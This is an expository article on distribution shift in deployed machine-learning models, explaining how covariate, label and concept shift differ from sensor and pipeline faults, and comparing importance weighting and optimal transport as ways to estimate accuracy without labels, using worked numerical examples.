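# Sensor faults, selection bias and missing data in deployed models: which shifts leave labels unchanged, and how to compare the monitors

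## Inputs, labels and what can change after deployment

Machine-learning models that score loan applicants, classify medical scans or predict equipment faults can lose accuracy after deployment. A sensor may decay, the cases may differ from those the model was trained on, or some of the values it needs may stop arriving. Model monitoring aims to detect such losses and find their causes. This is harder because the correct answers usually arrive late or not at all, so most monitoring methods assume that something about those answers has stayed the same. Methods differ in what they assume, and this difference alone can make a method work well on one kind of fault and fail on another.

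### Why the labels are missing

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input X and returns a prediction of a label Y. For a subscription business, X might be a customer's age, contract type and activity over the past month, and Y whether the customer will cancel (churn). Developers fit f to past cases whose labels they know, then measure its accuracy on labelled cases held out from the fitting. These held-out cases usually serve as the *reference data*, the labelled data on which the developers know how accurate the model is. *Deployment data* are the unlabelled inputs the model receives in use, typically grouped into daily or weekly batches. Papers on domain adaptation (methods for carrying a model from one population to another) call the two "source" and "target".

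In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues point out that churn becomes visible only after a period of inactivity, fraud after an investigation, a customer's report or a reversed payment, and a loan default months after the lending decision. A diagnosis may have to wait for laboratory results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the wait at several days for most card transactions, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical outcomes. Some labels never arrive because the model's own decision prevents them. For example, a bank does not find out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats that case separately from delay, because a delay unrelated to the model or the label only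 makes the accuracy figure out of date, while labels missing because of the model's decisions can bias it.

In the meantime, engineers compare this week's distribution of each input with the reference distribution and raise an alert when the two differ. Leest and colleagues note that practitioners rely on such measures even though these correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. A large change in the inputs may do less harm than a small one. The effect on accuracy depends on how the inputs relate to the labels and on whether that relation has stayed the same.

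### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. It factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution P(X, Y) always equals both P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first product, P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is how often each label occurs among cases with that input. In the second, P(Y) is how common each label is, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with that label. Both products matter for monitoring because each has different factors, one of which can be held fixed while the other changes.

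*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) the same. Amos Storkey gives a standard example in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A model uses people's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke, but a person with any given habit runs the same risk as before. The model's average accuracy can still fall if more people now have habits for which its predictions were already poor.

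*Label shift* is a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X|Y) the same. Medical papers often call it prevalence shift, and older machine-learning papers call it prior probability shift. For example, the proportion of patients who have flu rises during the winter flu season, but the symptoms of flu stay the same (Dolin, Li and colleagues, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025).

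Label shift changes P(Y|X). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a clinic's flu patients and 20% of its other patients have a cough. When one patient in ten has flu, the probability that a coughing patient has it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If three in ten have flu in January, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. It roughly doubles even though the cough rates in both groups stay the same. A monitor that assumes covariate shift treats P(Y|X) as fixed, so it would still use 31% in January.

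*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X). Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the example of patchy opacity on chest X-rays, which radiologists might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The strict definition also requires P(X) to stay fixed, but many writers use the term for any change in P(Y|X), and that wider sense is more useful for faults that disturb several things at once. Unlabelled data cannot establish whether concept shift has happened, because estimating a conditional distribution requires observations of both variables together (Kouw and Loog, *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, 2018).

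Without labels, choosing between covariate shift and label shift depends mostly on knowledge of cause and effect. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tie covariate shift to problems in which the input determines the label, and label shift to problems in which the label determines the input. Their example of the first is card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Medical diagnosis is usually of the second kind, because the disease produces the symptoms. If more people catch the disease, the way it produces symptoms can stay the same, so it is natural to hold P(X|Y) fixed.

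### True and recorded inputs

So far, X has stood for both the true input, such as a customer's activity or a patient's temperature, and the recorded value. The two can differ because a deployed model receives only a number produced by an instrument or a piece of software. From here on, X is the true input and X* is the recorded input, the value given to the model. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, then X* = X + 2.

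Two things can then change. A *population change* alters which cases occur or arrive, P(X, Y). A *recording change* alters how true values become recorded ones, P(X*|X), while the cases stay the same. Leest and colleagues take this distinction from the statistics of measurement and extend it to data pipelines, where they call the recording process "materialization". Labels also have a recording process, with its own errors, but Leest and colleagues leave it out, reasoning that it affects a model's measured performance but not its actual performance.

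Their running example is a music-streaming service whose logs suddenly contain fewer listening events. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic. Last month, 800 of the service's 1,000 subscribers listened and 200 did not. Of these, 5% of the listeners and 40% of the non-listeners will cancel, for a total of 120 cancellations. This month, the log shows activity for only 400 accounts and a zero for the other 600.

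One explanation is that 400 people stopped listening. If they now cancel at the same rate as other silent subscribers, the service will lose 20 of its remaining listeners and 240 of the 600 silent accounts.

The other explanation is a failed join. A join uses a shared identifier to match rows in one table to rows in another, here listening events to accounts. Suppose the identifiers of 400 listeners stopped matching and the pipeline filled in zero for them. Those 400 people are still listening, and only 20 of them will cancel. Adding the 80 cancellations among the 200 people who truly weren't listening gives 100 cancellations out of 600 recorded zeros.

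| | Reference month | 400 people stop listening | Join fails for 400 listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts with recorded activity | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Accounts recorded at zero | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Cancellations in total | 120 | 260 | 120 |
| Cancellation rate, truly silent accounts | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Cancellation rate, accounts recorded at zero | 40% | 40% | 17% |

The first two rows are identical in the last two columns. If activity is the model's only input, the model makes the same predictions in both cases, and no test on the recorded activity can tell them apart, however many accounts it covers. The remedies are quite different, since a population change may call for retraining or recalibrating the model, while a failed join may call for repairing the join.

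The table also shows that "P(Y|X) is unchanged" is incomplete unless we specify whether X is the true or the recorded activity. When people stop listening, the cancellation rate at each activity value stays the same for both, so this is covariate shift under either definition. When the join fails, nothing about the true activity changes, but the cancellation rate among recorded zeros drops from 40% to 17%.

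Both columns depend on simplifications. If the new silent subscribers were on holiday, P(Y|X) would change as well. If the join failed mainly for old accounts, whose owners cancel less often than other listeners, the 17% would be different.

There are often more than two possible explanations. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, describes a drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how young users behave. Or someone may have changed a table's format without telling anyone, while another input went stale. To choose among these explanations, an engineer needs evidence from outside the inputs, such as error logs, the time of each table's last update and the marketing calendar. The survey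 calls drift caused by changes in the world "natural" and drift caused by the data system "unnatural".

Those two terms do not quite match population change and recording change. An interviewee in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) recalled a pipeline filter that turned out, a few months later, to have excluded a quarter of the data. If the filter removed whole cases, the remaining values may all have been correct. The software fault would then be a population change, because it changed which cases arrived.

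### Where the older taxonomies put a changed instrument

Storkey's 2009 chapter sorts dataset shift into six kinds: covariate shift, prior probability shift, sample selection bias, deliberately rebalanced data, a change in the proportions of several contributing sources, and *domain shift*. Storkey defines domain shift as a change in the measuring system or method of description. The observed input is x = f(x₀), where x₀ is an unobserved quantity. The label depends on x₀ in the same way throughout, but the map f differs between training and use. Storkey's examples include inflation, which makes the same number of yen buy less each year, and a camera that moves from a well-lit to a badly lit place. In the notation of true and recorded inputs, x₀ is X, x is X*, and domain shift is a recording change.

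In the same chapter, Storkey also discusses sensors under selection bias, remarking that they may fail more often in the conditions that would produce extreme readings. A sensor that gives wrong readings therefore belongs to a different category from one that stops reporting in those conditions, even if the same worn part causes both faults.

Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardise the field's terminology. They found half a dozen names for dataset shift in general, and one published definition of covariate shift that required P(Y|X) to change where the others required it to stay the same. (Their own closing summary mistakenly defines prior probability shift with P(Y|X) held constant; the formal definition earlier in the paper holds P(X|Y) constant.) Their scheme has three main types, covariate, prior probability and concept shift, which come directly from the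 two factorisations. It separates these types from their causes, such as selection bias and an environment that changes over time, either of which can produce more than one type of shift.

These types do not include Storkey's domain shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat malfunctioning sensors as an example of selection bias, because sensors that fail at different rates leave some parts of the observed area over-represented. In the remaining class, P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. They set this class aside because they consider it rarer than the others and, for now, impossible to solve. The failed join falls into this class when it is described through its recorded inputs.

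Later papers kept the separate category. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) adds a fourth case to the usual three. In this case, the distribution of objects stays the same, but an unknown distortion changes the features that describe them, as when a camera views the same object from another angle. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) builds on Storkey's definition and introduces the term "measurement shift" for changes caused by the measuring system.

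### Where current guidance puts it

Much of the guidance that practitioners read today works with three types and files faulty instruments under the first. In DataEval's *Drift*, a documentation page for a software library that detects such changes, sensor degradation and biased sampling appear side by side as causes of covariate shift. Kouw and Loog likewise trace covariate shift both to selection bias and to data that go missing when measuring devices fail. The table of clinical examples in Dolin and colleagues is longer. Its entries under covariate shift include:

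- a change in patient demographics
- a new records system that leads to missing test results
- a switch in the units of laboratory results
- a new assay for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart damage, whose results are not comparable with those of the old assay

The first of these is a population change. The other three are, on their face, recording changes.

To justify the grouping, Dombrowski and colleagues follow Storkey in describing a change of scanner as a change in the map from the patient's anatomy to the image. Because a change in the map affects the input, they conclude that it is a subcategory of covariate shift. Their argument establishes that the distribution of the inputs changes, but covariate shift also requires P(Y|input) to stay the same at every value of the input that the model receives. A drifting sensor, a skewed intake of cases and a missing laboratory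 result may not all meet this second condition, so each has to be tested separately.

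## Three meanings of "the labels are unchanged"

Suppose the thermometer that reads two degrees high is in a hospital where a model uses temperature to predict which patients have a bacterial infection. The claim that the fault leaves the labels unchanged could mean any of three things.

*Same case, same label.* A faulty thermometer may record a patient's 38°C temperature as 40°C, but the error does not change whether the patient has an infection. Likewise, a smudge on a lens does not change what was in front of the camera. If the same kinds of cases keep arriving, only the recording has changed. Almost any instrument or pipeline fault leaves labels unchanged in this sense. The exceptions are faults that people act on. If the label is whether the patient is still ill after a week, and a false fever reading leads a doctor to prescribe an antibiotic, the fault has changed the label.

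*Label preservation under a map* means that the label distribution at the reading T(x) is now the same as it used to be at x. Here T(x) = x + 2, so patients recorded at 40°C now have infections about as often as patients recorded at 38°C used to.

*Covariate shift.* Patients recorded at 40°C now have infections as often as patients recorded at 40°C used to.

For the faulty thermometer, the statement about individual patients and label preservation under x + 2 are both true. Covariate shift is false unless infections are equally common at 38°C and 40°C. If the thermometers work and more feverish patients arrive, covariate shift may well be true and label preservation under x + 2 false. The statement about individual patients doesn't help in that case, because the patients are different. One of these claims can therefore be true while another is false, and each monitoring method relies on a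 particular one.

### Label preservation and its error bound

*Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* (Courty, Flamary and colleagues, 2015) gives an exact version of label preservation. The paper reuses labelled data from one setting to train a classifier for another. It assumes that an unknown, possibly nonlinear map T moves inputs from the reference data s to the deployment data t without changing their label distribution: P_t(Y|T(x)) = P_s(Y|x). Its physical examples are changed recording conditions, sensor drift and thermal noise. Thermal noise fits this assumption badly, because it can give two patients with the same temperature different readings, whereas a map has one output for each input.

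Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, brought the idea into monitoring, as the basis of a method for tracing a loss of accuracy to particular inputs. They also loosened it. Under their Definition 5.1, a shift is ε-approximately label-preserving with respect to T if two conditions hold:

1. T carries the reference inputs onto the deployment inputs, so that if X follows P_s(X), then T(X) follows P_t(X).
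2. For every reference input x, d_TV(P_t(Y|T(x)), P_s(Y|x)) ≤ ε.

The symbol d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a yes-or-no label, it is the difference in the probability of "yes". If the infection rate used to be 30% among patients at 38°C and is now 34% among those recorded at 40°C, the distance at that input is 0.04.

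This definition gives a way to estimate performance without new labels. For each labelled reference case, we apply T to the input, run the model on the result, and score the prediction against the original label. By Theorem 5.2, if the shift is ε-approximately label-preserving and the loss's absolute value never exceeds 1, the average loss estimated this way differs from the true deployment loss by at most 2ε.

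The proof uses Condition 1 to write both losses as averages over the same reference inputs. At each input x, the model makes one prediction, f(T(x)), and the two averages differ only in the label distribution used to score it. Changing the label distribution by a total variation distance of ε changes the average of a function with values between −1 and 1 by at most 2ε, and averaging over x cannot make the gap larger. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as an error rate, the same argument bounds the gap by ε. For example, if ε is 0.03 and the error rate measured with the transferred labels is 12%, the true rate is between 9% and 15%.

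Decker and colleagues concede that the assumption may look restrictive, but point out that estimating performance without labels always requires some assumption. They argue that this one suits the usual causes of trouble in deployment, because physical changes in the environment, hardware degradation and other data-quality problems can change the inputs without necessarily affecting the label.

That argument supports "same case, same label", but the definition requires more. A single map must describe the fault, and cases that now share a recorded value must have had similar label distributions before the fault. A fixed offset meets both requirements, but some other faults on the list do not.

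The theorem also assumes that T is known. Engineers have to estimate it, and Decker and colleagues do so with optimal transport, which pairs deployment inputs with reference inputs so as to minimise a total, usually of the squared distances between them. The bound has no term for errors in this pairing. Unlabelled data can show whether an estimated map satisfies condition 1, which concerns only inputs, but not whether it satisfies condition 2. When Decker and colleagues corrupted images themselves, and so knew the true pairs, the estimated pairing gave the right label in more than 85% of cases, but it gave some images the wrong label even though the corruption had changed no labels.

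### What label preservation rules out

Two consequences follow directly from the definition, and both can expose a false assumption before anyone has case-by-case labels.

The overall frequency of each label can change by at most ε. The share of infected patients in the deployment data is the average of P_t(infected|T(x)) over the reference inputs, and the share in the reference data is the average of P_s(infected|x) over the same inputs. The two probabilities differ by at most ε at every x, so their averages differ by at most ε.

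This excludes most label shift. In the flu clinic, the share of patients with flu rose from 10% to 30%, so ε is at least 0.2 under any map. When 400 subscribers to the music service stopped listening, cancellations rose from 12% to 26%, so ε is at least 0.14. The service can reject a claim that ε is 0.02 even if it knows only how many customers left this month, and not which ones. Stable totals do not prove that ε is small, since two groups of customers could have swapped cancellation rates.

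The other consequence arises when T sends two different reference inputs, a and b, to the same recorded value z. The deployment data have only one label distribution at z, and it must lie within ε of both the old distribution at a and the old distribution at b. By the triangle inequality, ε must then be at least half the distance between those two old distributions.

Suppose the streaming service's join fails for every account, so that all 1,000 show zero activity. Listeners used to cancel at a rate of 5% and silent subscribers at 40%. These rates differ by 0.35, so ε is at least 0.175. It is 0.28, because the 1,000 accounts at zero now have a combined cancellation rate of 12%, which is 28 points below the old rate for silent subscribers. The fault has not changed anyone's decision to cancel, yet both label preservation with a small ε and covariate shift fail. The earlier version of the fault,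 which hit only half of the listeners, does not fit the definition at all if activity is the only input, because listeners with the same activity end up with two different recorded values, and a map can assign only one value to each input.

A large ε does not always make the estimate wrong, however. If only the recording has changed and the engineers know the true map T, then moving the reference inputs and keeping their labels reproduces the deployment data exactly. In the total join failure, the model gives every account its prediction for zero activity, and 12% of the accounts cancel. The transferred labels match this situation, so the estimated loss is correct, even though the theorem guarantees only that an estimated error rate is within 0.28 of the true one. "Same case, same label" and a known T are enough to estimate the average loss correctly. A small ε matters when those two conditions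 are less certain.

Merging destroys information about individual cases. An account at zero might belong to a listener or to someone who left months ago, and the recorded value no longer distinguishes them. Decker and colleagues give each deployment input the label of the reference input that T mapped to it, but after a merge there is more than one such reference input. In one of their examples, a zigzag line drawn across a handwritten 4 joins its two upper strokes, and the model then classifies it as a 9. If a corrupted 4 and a corrupted 9 produced the same image, ε would be at least one half.

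### One change in the inputs, two causes

Suppose the true input X in the reference data follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The label is Y = X + e, where e is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The model predicts its input, f(x) = x, and the sensor starts out accurate. The model's error is then −e, and its mean squared error is 0.25.

Suppose the recorded inputs now follow N(1, 1). If the sensor has developed an offset and reads 1 too high, the model predicts X + 1 while the label is still X + e, so the error is 1 − e and the mean squared error is 1.25. If the sensor is fine and the population's mean has risen by 1, the model predicts X, the label is X + e, and the mean squared error is still 0.25.

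Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It weights each labelled reference case by the ratio of deployment density to reference density at its input, here exp(x − ½), so cases with higher inputs count for more. But the squared error in the reference data is e² at every input, so reweighting makes no difference and the estimate is 0.25.

Optimal transport assumes that each case keeps its label when its input shifts. With one input, the pairing that minimizes total squared distance matches the lowest reference input with the lowest deployment input, and so on upwards. This gives T(x) = x + 1, so a deployment input of 1.7 takes the label of a reference case at 0.7. The estimated squared error is 1.25.

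| Cause of the change | True squared error | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor reads 1 too high | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Population mean rises by 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Each method gives the same answer in both rows because it receives the same reference data and deployment inputs. Each is exactly right in one row. For the offset, label preservation holds with ε = 0. (The theorem does not strictly apply because squared error has no upper limit, but with ε = 0 the two averages are equal even without one.) For the population change, covariate shift holds exactly. The average label rises from 0 to 1 in that case and, by the argument from label frequencies, ε is at least 0.34 for any map.

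The results of the two methods can't be treated as a range that contains the true added error. Any offset c combined with a population mean of 1 − c produces recorded inputs that follow N(1, 1), and the added squared error is c². With an offset of 0.5 and a population mean of 0.5, the added error is 0.25, which is inside the range. But with an offset of 3 and a population mean that has fallen to −2, it is 9, which is outside it.

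Leest and colleagues found the same pattern in customer data from a music-streaming service. They trained a model to predict cancellations and simulated a change in behaviour by sampling more low-activity users. They simulated a failed join by setting the activity features to zero for a random half of the rows. They then combined the two. The figures below are average absolute errors, over 30 draws, in estimates of the model's F1-score, a measure of classification performance between 0 and 1. The "no change" column shows the error from assuming that the score stayed the same.

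| Simulated change | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

In four of the six results, a method faced the wrong kind of change or a mixture of the two, and each time it did worse than assuming no change. When behaviour changed, optimal transport's estimate of the F1-score was off by 0.41, more than three times the error from assuming no change. The results come from a single dataset with simulated faults, so the errors may differ in size on other systems, but their direction matches what the worked example predicts.

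Even someone who is sure that the sensor is at fault must still choose which fault to assume. N(0, 1) is symmetric, so the map 1 − x carries it onto N(1, 1), just as x + 1 does. The map 1 − x would describe a sensor with reversed polarity as well as an offset, and under it the model's squared error would be 5.25. Optimal transport selects x + 1 because that map moves the inputs less, but preferring the smaller movement is an assumption about how sensors fail. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mirror image of a normal distribution to explain why image-translation programs can match the overall distribution perfectly and still turn a 2 into a 9. It reports that, under mild conditions, every continuous distribution has rearrangements that leave it unchanged.

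They also prove that a single known pair, one case seen both before and after the transformation, can be enough to determine T. The theorem requires each input to affect only some of the outputs, in a pattern that makes it possible to isolate each input's influence. In the example above, measuring one item with both the suspect sensor and a trusted one would provide the equivalent of such a pair. Suppose the trusted sensor reads 0.8. A reading of 1.8 from the suspect sensor points to the offset, 0.2 to the reversed sensor, and 0.8 to a change in the population. This check takes little effort, and no number of unlabelled readings from the suspect sensor alone can replace it.

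### Why more unlabelled data do not help

The worked example is an instance of a general result. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who knows the reference distribution P_s(X, Y) and the deployment input distribution P_t(X) exactly. It proves that this person can determine the deployment accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P_t(Y|X).

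One direction is immediate, since P_t(X) and P_t(Y|X) together determine the accuracy of any classifier. For the other, suppose that two different versions of P_t(Y|X) fit everything the person knows. We can then build a classifier that answers "no" wherever "yes" is more likely under the first version than under the second, and "yes" wherever it is less likely. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first version than under the second, and the person cannot tell which rate is the true one.

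Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, and that a method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift. In the flu clinic, suppose the model diagnoses flu in every patient with a cough. In the reference data, 26% of patients cough and the model is wrong about 20% of all patients. In January, 38% cough. If this is label shift, more patients have flu but its symptoms are the same, so the model still misses 20% of flu patients and misdiagnoses 20% of the others, and its error rate stays at 20%. If it is covariate shift instead, the chance of flu given a cough is still 31%, and the error rate rises to 28%.

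Their illustration uses two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class, and they state that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. Their derivation contains a sign error, so this claim is slightly too strong. If the classes are equally common in the reference data, a classifier whose dividing point is exactly halfway between them has the same error rate under both assumptions. Any other dividing point gives two different rates, which is enough to support their conclusion.

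The result also shows which meanings of "unchanged" determine P_t(Y|X). Under covariate shift, it must equal the old one wherever the reference data cover the deployment inputs. Label preservation with ε = 0 determines it once someone supplies T. "Same case, same label" alone does not determine it, because it places no limit on how the recording might have changed.

The coverage condition is easy to overlook. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied when labelled old data and unlabelled new data are enough to learn a good classifier for the new data. In one example, they place the reference inputs at odd multiples of a tiny number, all labelled 0, and the deployment inputs at even multiples, all labelled 1. Any simple threshold rule splits the two sets of inputs in nearly the same proportions. The sets have no values in common, so P(Y|x)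 differs at no shared value and covariate shift holds. Yet a threshold rule that is perfect on the reference data is wrong on almost all of the deployment data.

Their proof compares two labellings that agree on every reference input and disagree on every deployment input. On deployment inputs, a classifier's error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, so any learning method does badly on at least one. Their theorems concern learning, but the construction defeats monitoring too, because a model with a 10% error rate under one labelling has a 90% error rate under the other, and covariate shift holds under both. Ben-David and colleagues add that the problem remains if each distribution gives a very small weight to the other's points, so a nominal overlap is not enough in practice.

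They also show that importance weighting can fail when the covariate shift assumption is false. In their example, reference inputs lie between 0 and 1, and all have label 1 except those in a short stretch near the top, which have label 0. The deployment inputs all lie above that stretch. The learner may use only rules that predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. If the deployment labels are 1, as in the reference data, training on reweighted cases gives almost no errors, while ordinary training gets everything wrong. If the deployment labels are 0, training on reweighted cases gets almost everything wrong, while ordinary training makes no errors. The labelled reference data and the deployment inputs are the same in both cases.

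*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to models that return a list of plausible labels, where the list should include the right one with a stated probability for every class. Han and colleagues construct two deployment distributions that match all the available data but assign a class to different inputs. Without deployment labels, a method that meets the stated probability under both has to return longer lists than necessary under one of them. More unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of P_t(X) but don't help identify which distribution is real. Han and colleagues add that guarantees remain possible under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links the training and deployment data.

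Unchanged inputs do not prove safety either. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* that the deployment inputs can have the same distribution as the reference inputs while the labels have changed arbitrarily. They propose a weaker assumption than covariate or label shift, called sparse joint shift. The labels and a few inputs may change together, as when cancellations rise in some US states and fall in others, but the other inputs must keep the same distribution among cases that share a label and the same values of the shifted inputs. If the other inputs differ enough between these groups, the unlabelled data determine how the labels and shifted inputs changed.

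This assumption helps with some population changes that neither standard assumption covers. But it is still about recorded values, so a sensor offset can break it. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, patients recorded at 40°C have the heart rates of patients at 38°C. If heart rate rises with temperature among patients with the same diagnosis, the fault changes the distribution of heart rate at a recorded 40°C, even though it doesn't affect the heart rate readings themselves.

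## Sensor and hardware degradation

The thermometer's offset is a mild fault because anyone who knows its size can subtract it to recover the true temperature. Many other faults permanently discard part of the true value. Whether a fault is reversible often matters more for monitoring than how far it shifts the readings.

### Common faults as recording changes

All the faults below change P(X*|X), the rule that turns true values into recorded ones.

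Gain drift multiplies the true value X by a factor g, so the sensor reports X* = gX. A pressure gauge with g = 0.9 reads 10% low. Dividing by g recovers the true pressure as long as the reading stays within the gauge's range. If a camera's gain rises so far that every bright area comes out white, no later correction can recover the differences between them.

A noisy sensor gives X* = X + n, where X is the true value and n is drawn anew for each reading. Even if we know the distribution of n, we don't know its value in a particular reading, so we cannot recover X from one reading alone. The average of many readings of the same object comes close to X.

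A dead pixel gives the same value whatever light falls on it. Replacing one number in the image with a constant is a simple change, but it can't be reversed. Neighbouring pixels usually allow a good guess at the missing value. Dirt on a lens can hide a whole patch, which is harder to estimate from the surrounding pixels. It can also blur the image by scattering light. Software can partly undo the blur, but this amplifies any noise in the fine detail.

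An ageing detector may combine several of these faults. A well-studied example is the metal-oxide gas sensor, whose electrical resistance changes when it meets a gas. Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* that the sensor's surface reorganises over time and that gases from earlier measurements bind to it, sometimes irreversibly. The sensor's response to the same gas under the same conditions therefore varies gradually and unpredictably. On any one day, a map from true values to readings may describe the drift well. Over a month, the same true value produces many different readings, so the drift looks like noise if a monitor pools the month's data and ignores the dates.

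Replacing a scanner or updating its firmware changes how images are recorded, usually on a known date. Whether software can convert the new images to match the old ones depends on what information each recording process discards.

The table assumes that the label depends on the part of the input that the fault affects.

| Fault | Is the true value recoverable? | Does a map preserve the labels? | Does covariate shift hold? |
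| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offset or gain drift | Yes, within the instrument's range | Yes | No |
| Added noise | Only by averaging repeated readings | No | No |
| Dead pixel or dirt on a lens | Only as far as the rest of the image reveals it | Only as far as the rest of the image reveals the label | Only under the same condition |
| Ageing detector | Often, with frequent calibration | Perhaps over short periods | No |
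| New scanner or firmware | Depends on what the processing discards | If the new image shows the label as clearly as the old | Often impossible to test |

"Same case, same label" holds in every row unless people act on the faulty readings. A dead pixel in the empty corner of an X-ray satisfies all three meanings of "unchanged", because the label never depended on that pixel. Where covariate shift fails, assuming label shift instead doesn't help. Label shift requires P(X*|Y) to stay fixed, but a thermometer that reads high changes it by raising the recorded temperatures of infected patients too.

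### How noise changes the best prediction

In the earlier example, X follows N(0, 1), the label is Y = X + e, where e has variance 0.25, and the model predicts whatever the sensor reads. With an accurate sensor, the model's mean squared error is 0.25. If the sensor starts to add independent noise n with variance 1, the recorded inputs follow N(0, 2). The model's error becomes n − e, and its mean squared error rises by 1 to 1.25.

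The average label at a reading of 2 used to be 2. Such a reading now often comes from a smaller true value and a positive n, because true values near zero are more common than extreme ones. The best prediction has slope Cov(Y, X*)/Var(X*) = 1/2, so the average label at a reading of 2 has fallen to 1, and the covariate shift assumption fails. Retraining the model on noisy readings would halve its slope and reduce the squared error to 0.75. This is still 0.5 above the original error because the noisy readings carry less information, which only a better sensor or repeated readings can recover.

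Label preservation fails as well. Among cases with the same reading, the labels now have a variance of 0.75, up from 0.25. A map can match the means of the old and new label distributions, but it cannot reduce the variance of the new one. Even with equal means, the total variation distance is about 0.26, so ε is at least 0.26 under any map.

Importance weighting still estimates an error of 0.25, as it did for the offset, so it predicts no rise. Optimal transport multiplies every input by √2, the smallest change that turns N(0, 1) into N(0, 2), and so scores the prediction √2X against the label X + e. The estimated error is (√2 − 1)² + 0.25, or about 0.42, a rise of 0.17 when the true rise is 1.

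That estimate would be exactly right for a sensor whose gain had drifted to √2. But the recorded inputs would look the same if the sensor were fine and the population had become more varied.

| Why the readings have variance 2 | True rise in squared error | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor adds noise of variance 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Sensor gain drifts to √2 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
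| True values spread out to variance 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Both methods understate the damage from noise, whereas for the offset one of them was right whatever the cause. Measuring one item with a trusted sensor as well, which exposed the offset, is also less informative here, because a gap of 0.8 between the two sensors could be a constant offset or a single draw of noise. Measuring one item repeatedly with the suspect sensor works better, because the scatter of the readings gives the noise variance without any labels.

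### Is a new scanner covariate shift?

Dombrowski and colleagues class a change of scanner as covariate shift. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens when engineers replace a model with one trained on newer data, also lists sensor upgrades among the sources of covariate shift. Its example is a hospital model updated with images from another hospital's new scanners. The paper writes the covariate shift assumption as P(y|x) = P̃(y|x̃), with a tilde for the shifted data. If x̃ is the new version of x, this formula describes label preservation, because covariate shift needs the same input value on both sides.

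Researchers who work with chemical sensors tend to use other terms. The widely used *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012) is meant for work on "sensor/concept drift", which implies that P(Y|X*) changes. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) defines sensor drift as a change in the distribution of the sensor's response after adjusting for recorded conditions, such as the gas present and its concentration. This is close to a change in P(X*|X) and does not specify whether P(Y|X*) changes.

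Both camps can be right, depending on how much the old and new inputs overlap. The thermometer that reads two degrees high produces readings that also appear in the reference data, so the covariate shift assumption is false. If it read 30 degrees high, no reference patient would share a reading with a deployment patient. As in Ben-David and colleagues' example, nothing would contradict the assumption, but importance weighting would have no relevant cases to reweight.

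The effective sample size, a common measure of how many cases meaningfully contribute to a weighted estimate, falls quickly as an offset grows. When an offset c shifts readings that followed N(0, 1), it falls by a factor of exp(c²). For a thousand reference cases, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 370 at an offset of 1, 18 at an offset of 2, and less than one at an offset of 3.

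Tiny changes to individual pixels can add up to a large difference between sets of images. Suppose a new scanner brightens each of a million independent pixels by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Few people would notice, but the two sets of images would be as far apart as two sets of single readings offset by 10 standard deviations. Real pixels are correlated, so the exact figure would differ, but a program can easily learn to tell two scanners' images apart almost every time. The claim that the change is covariate shift is then hard to refute and of little use for monitoring.

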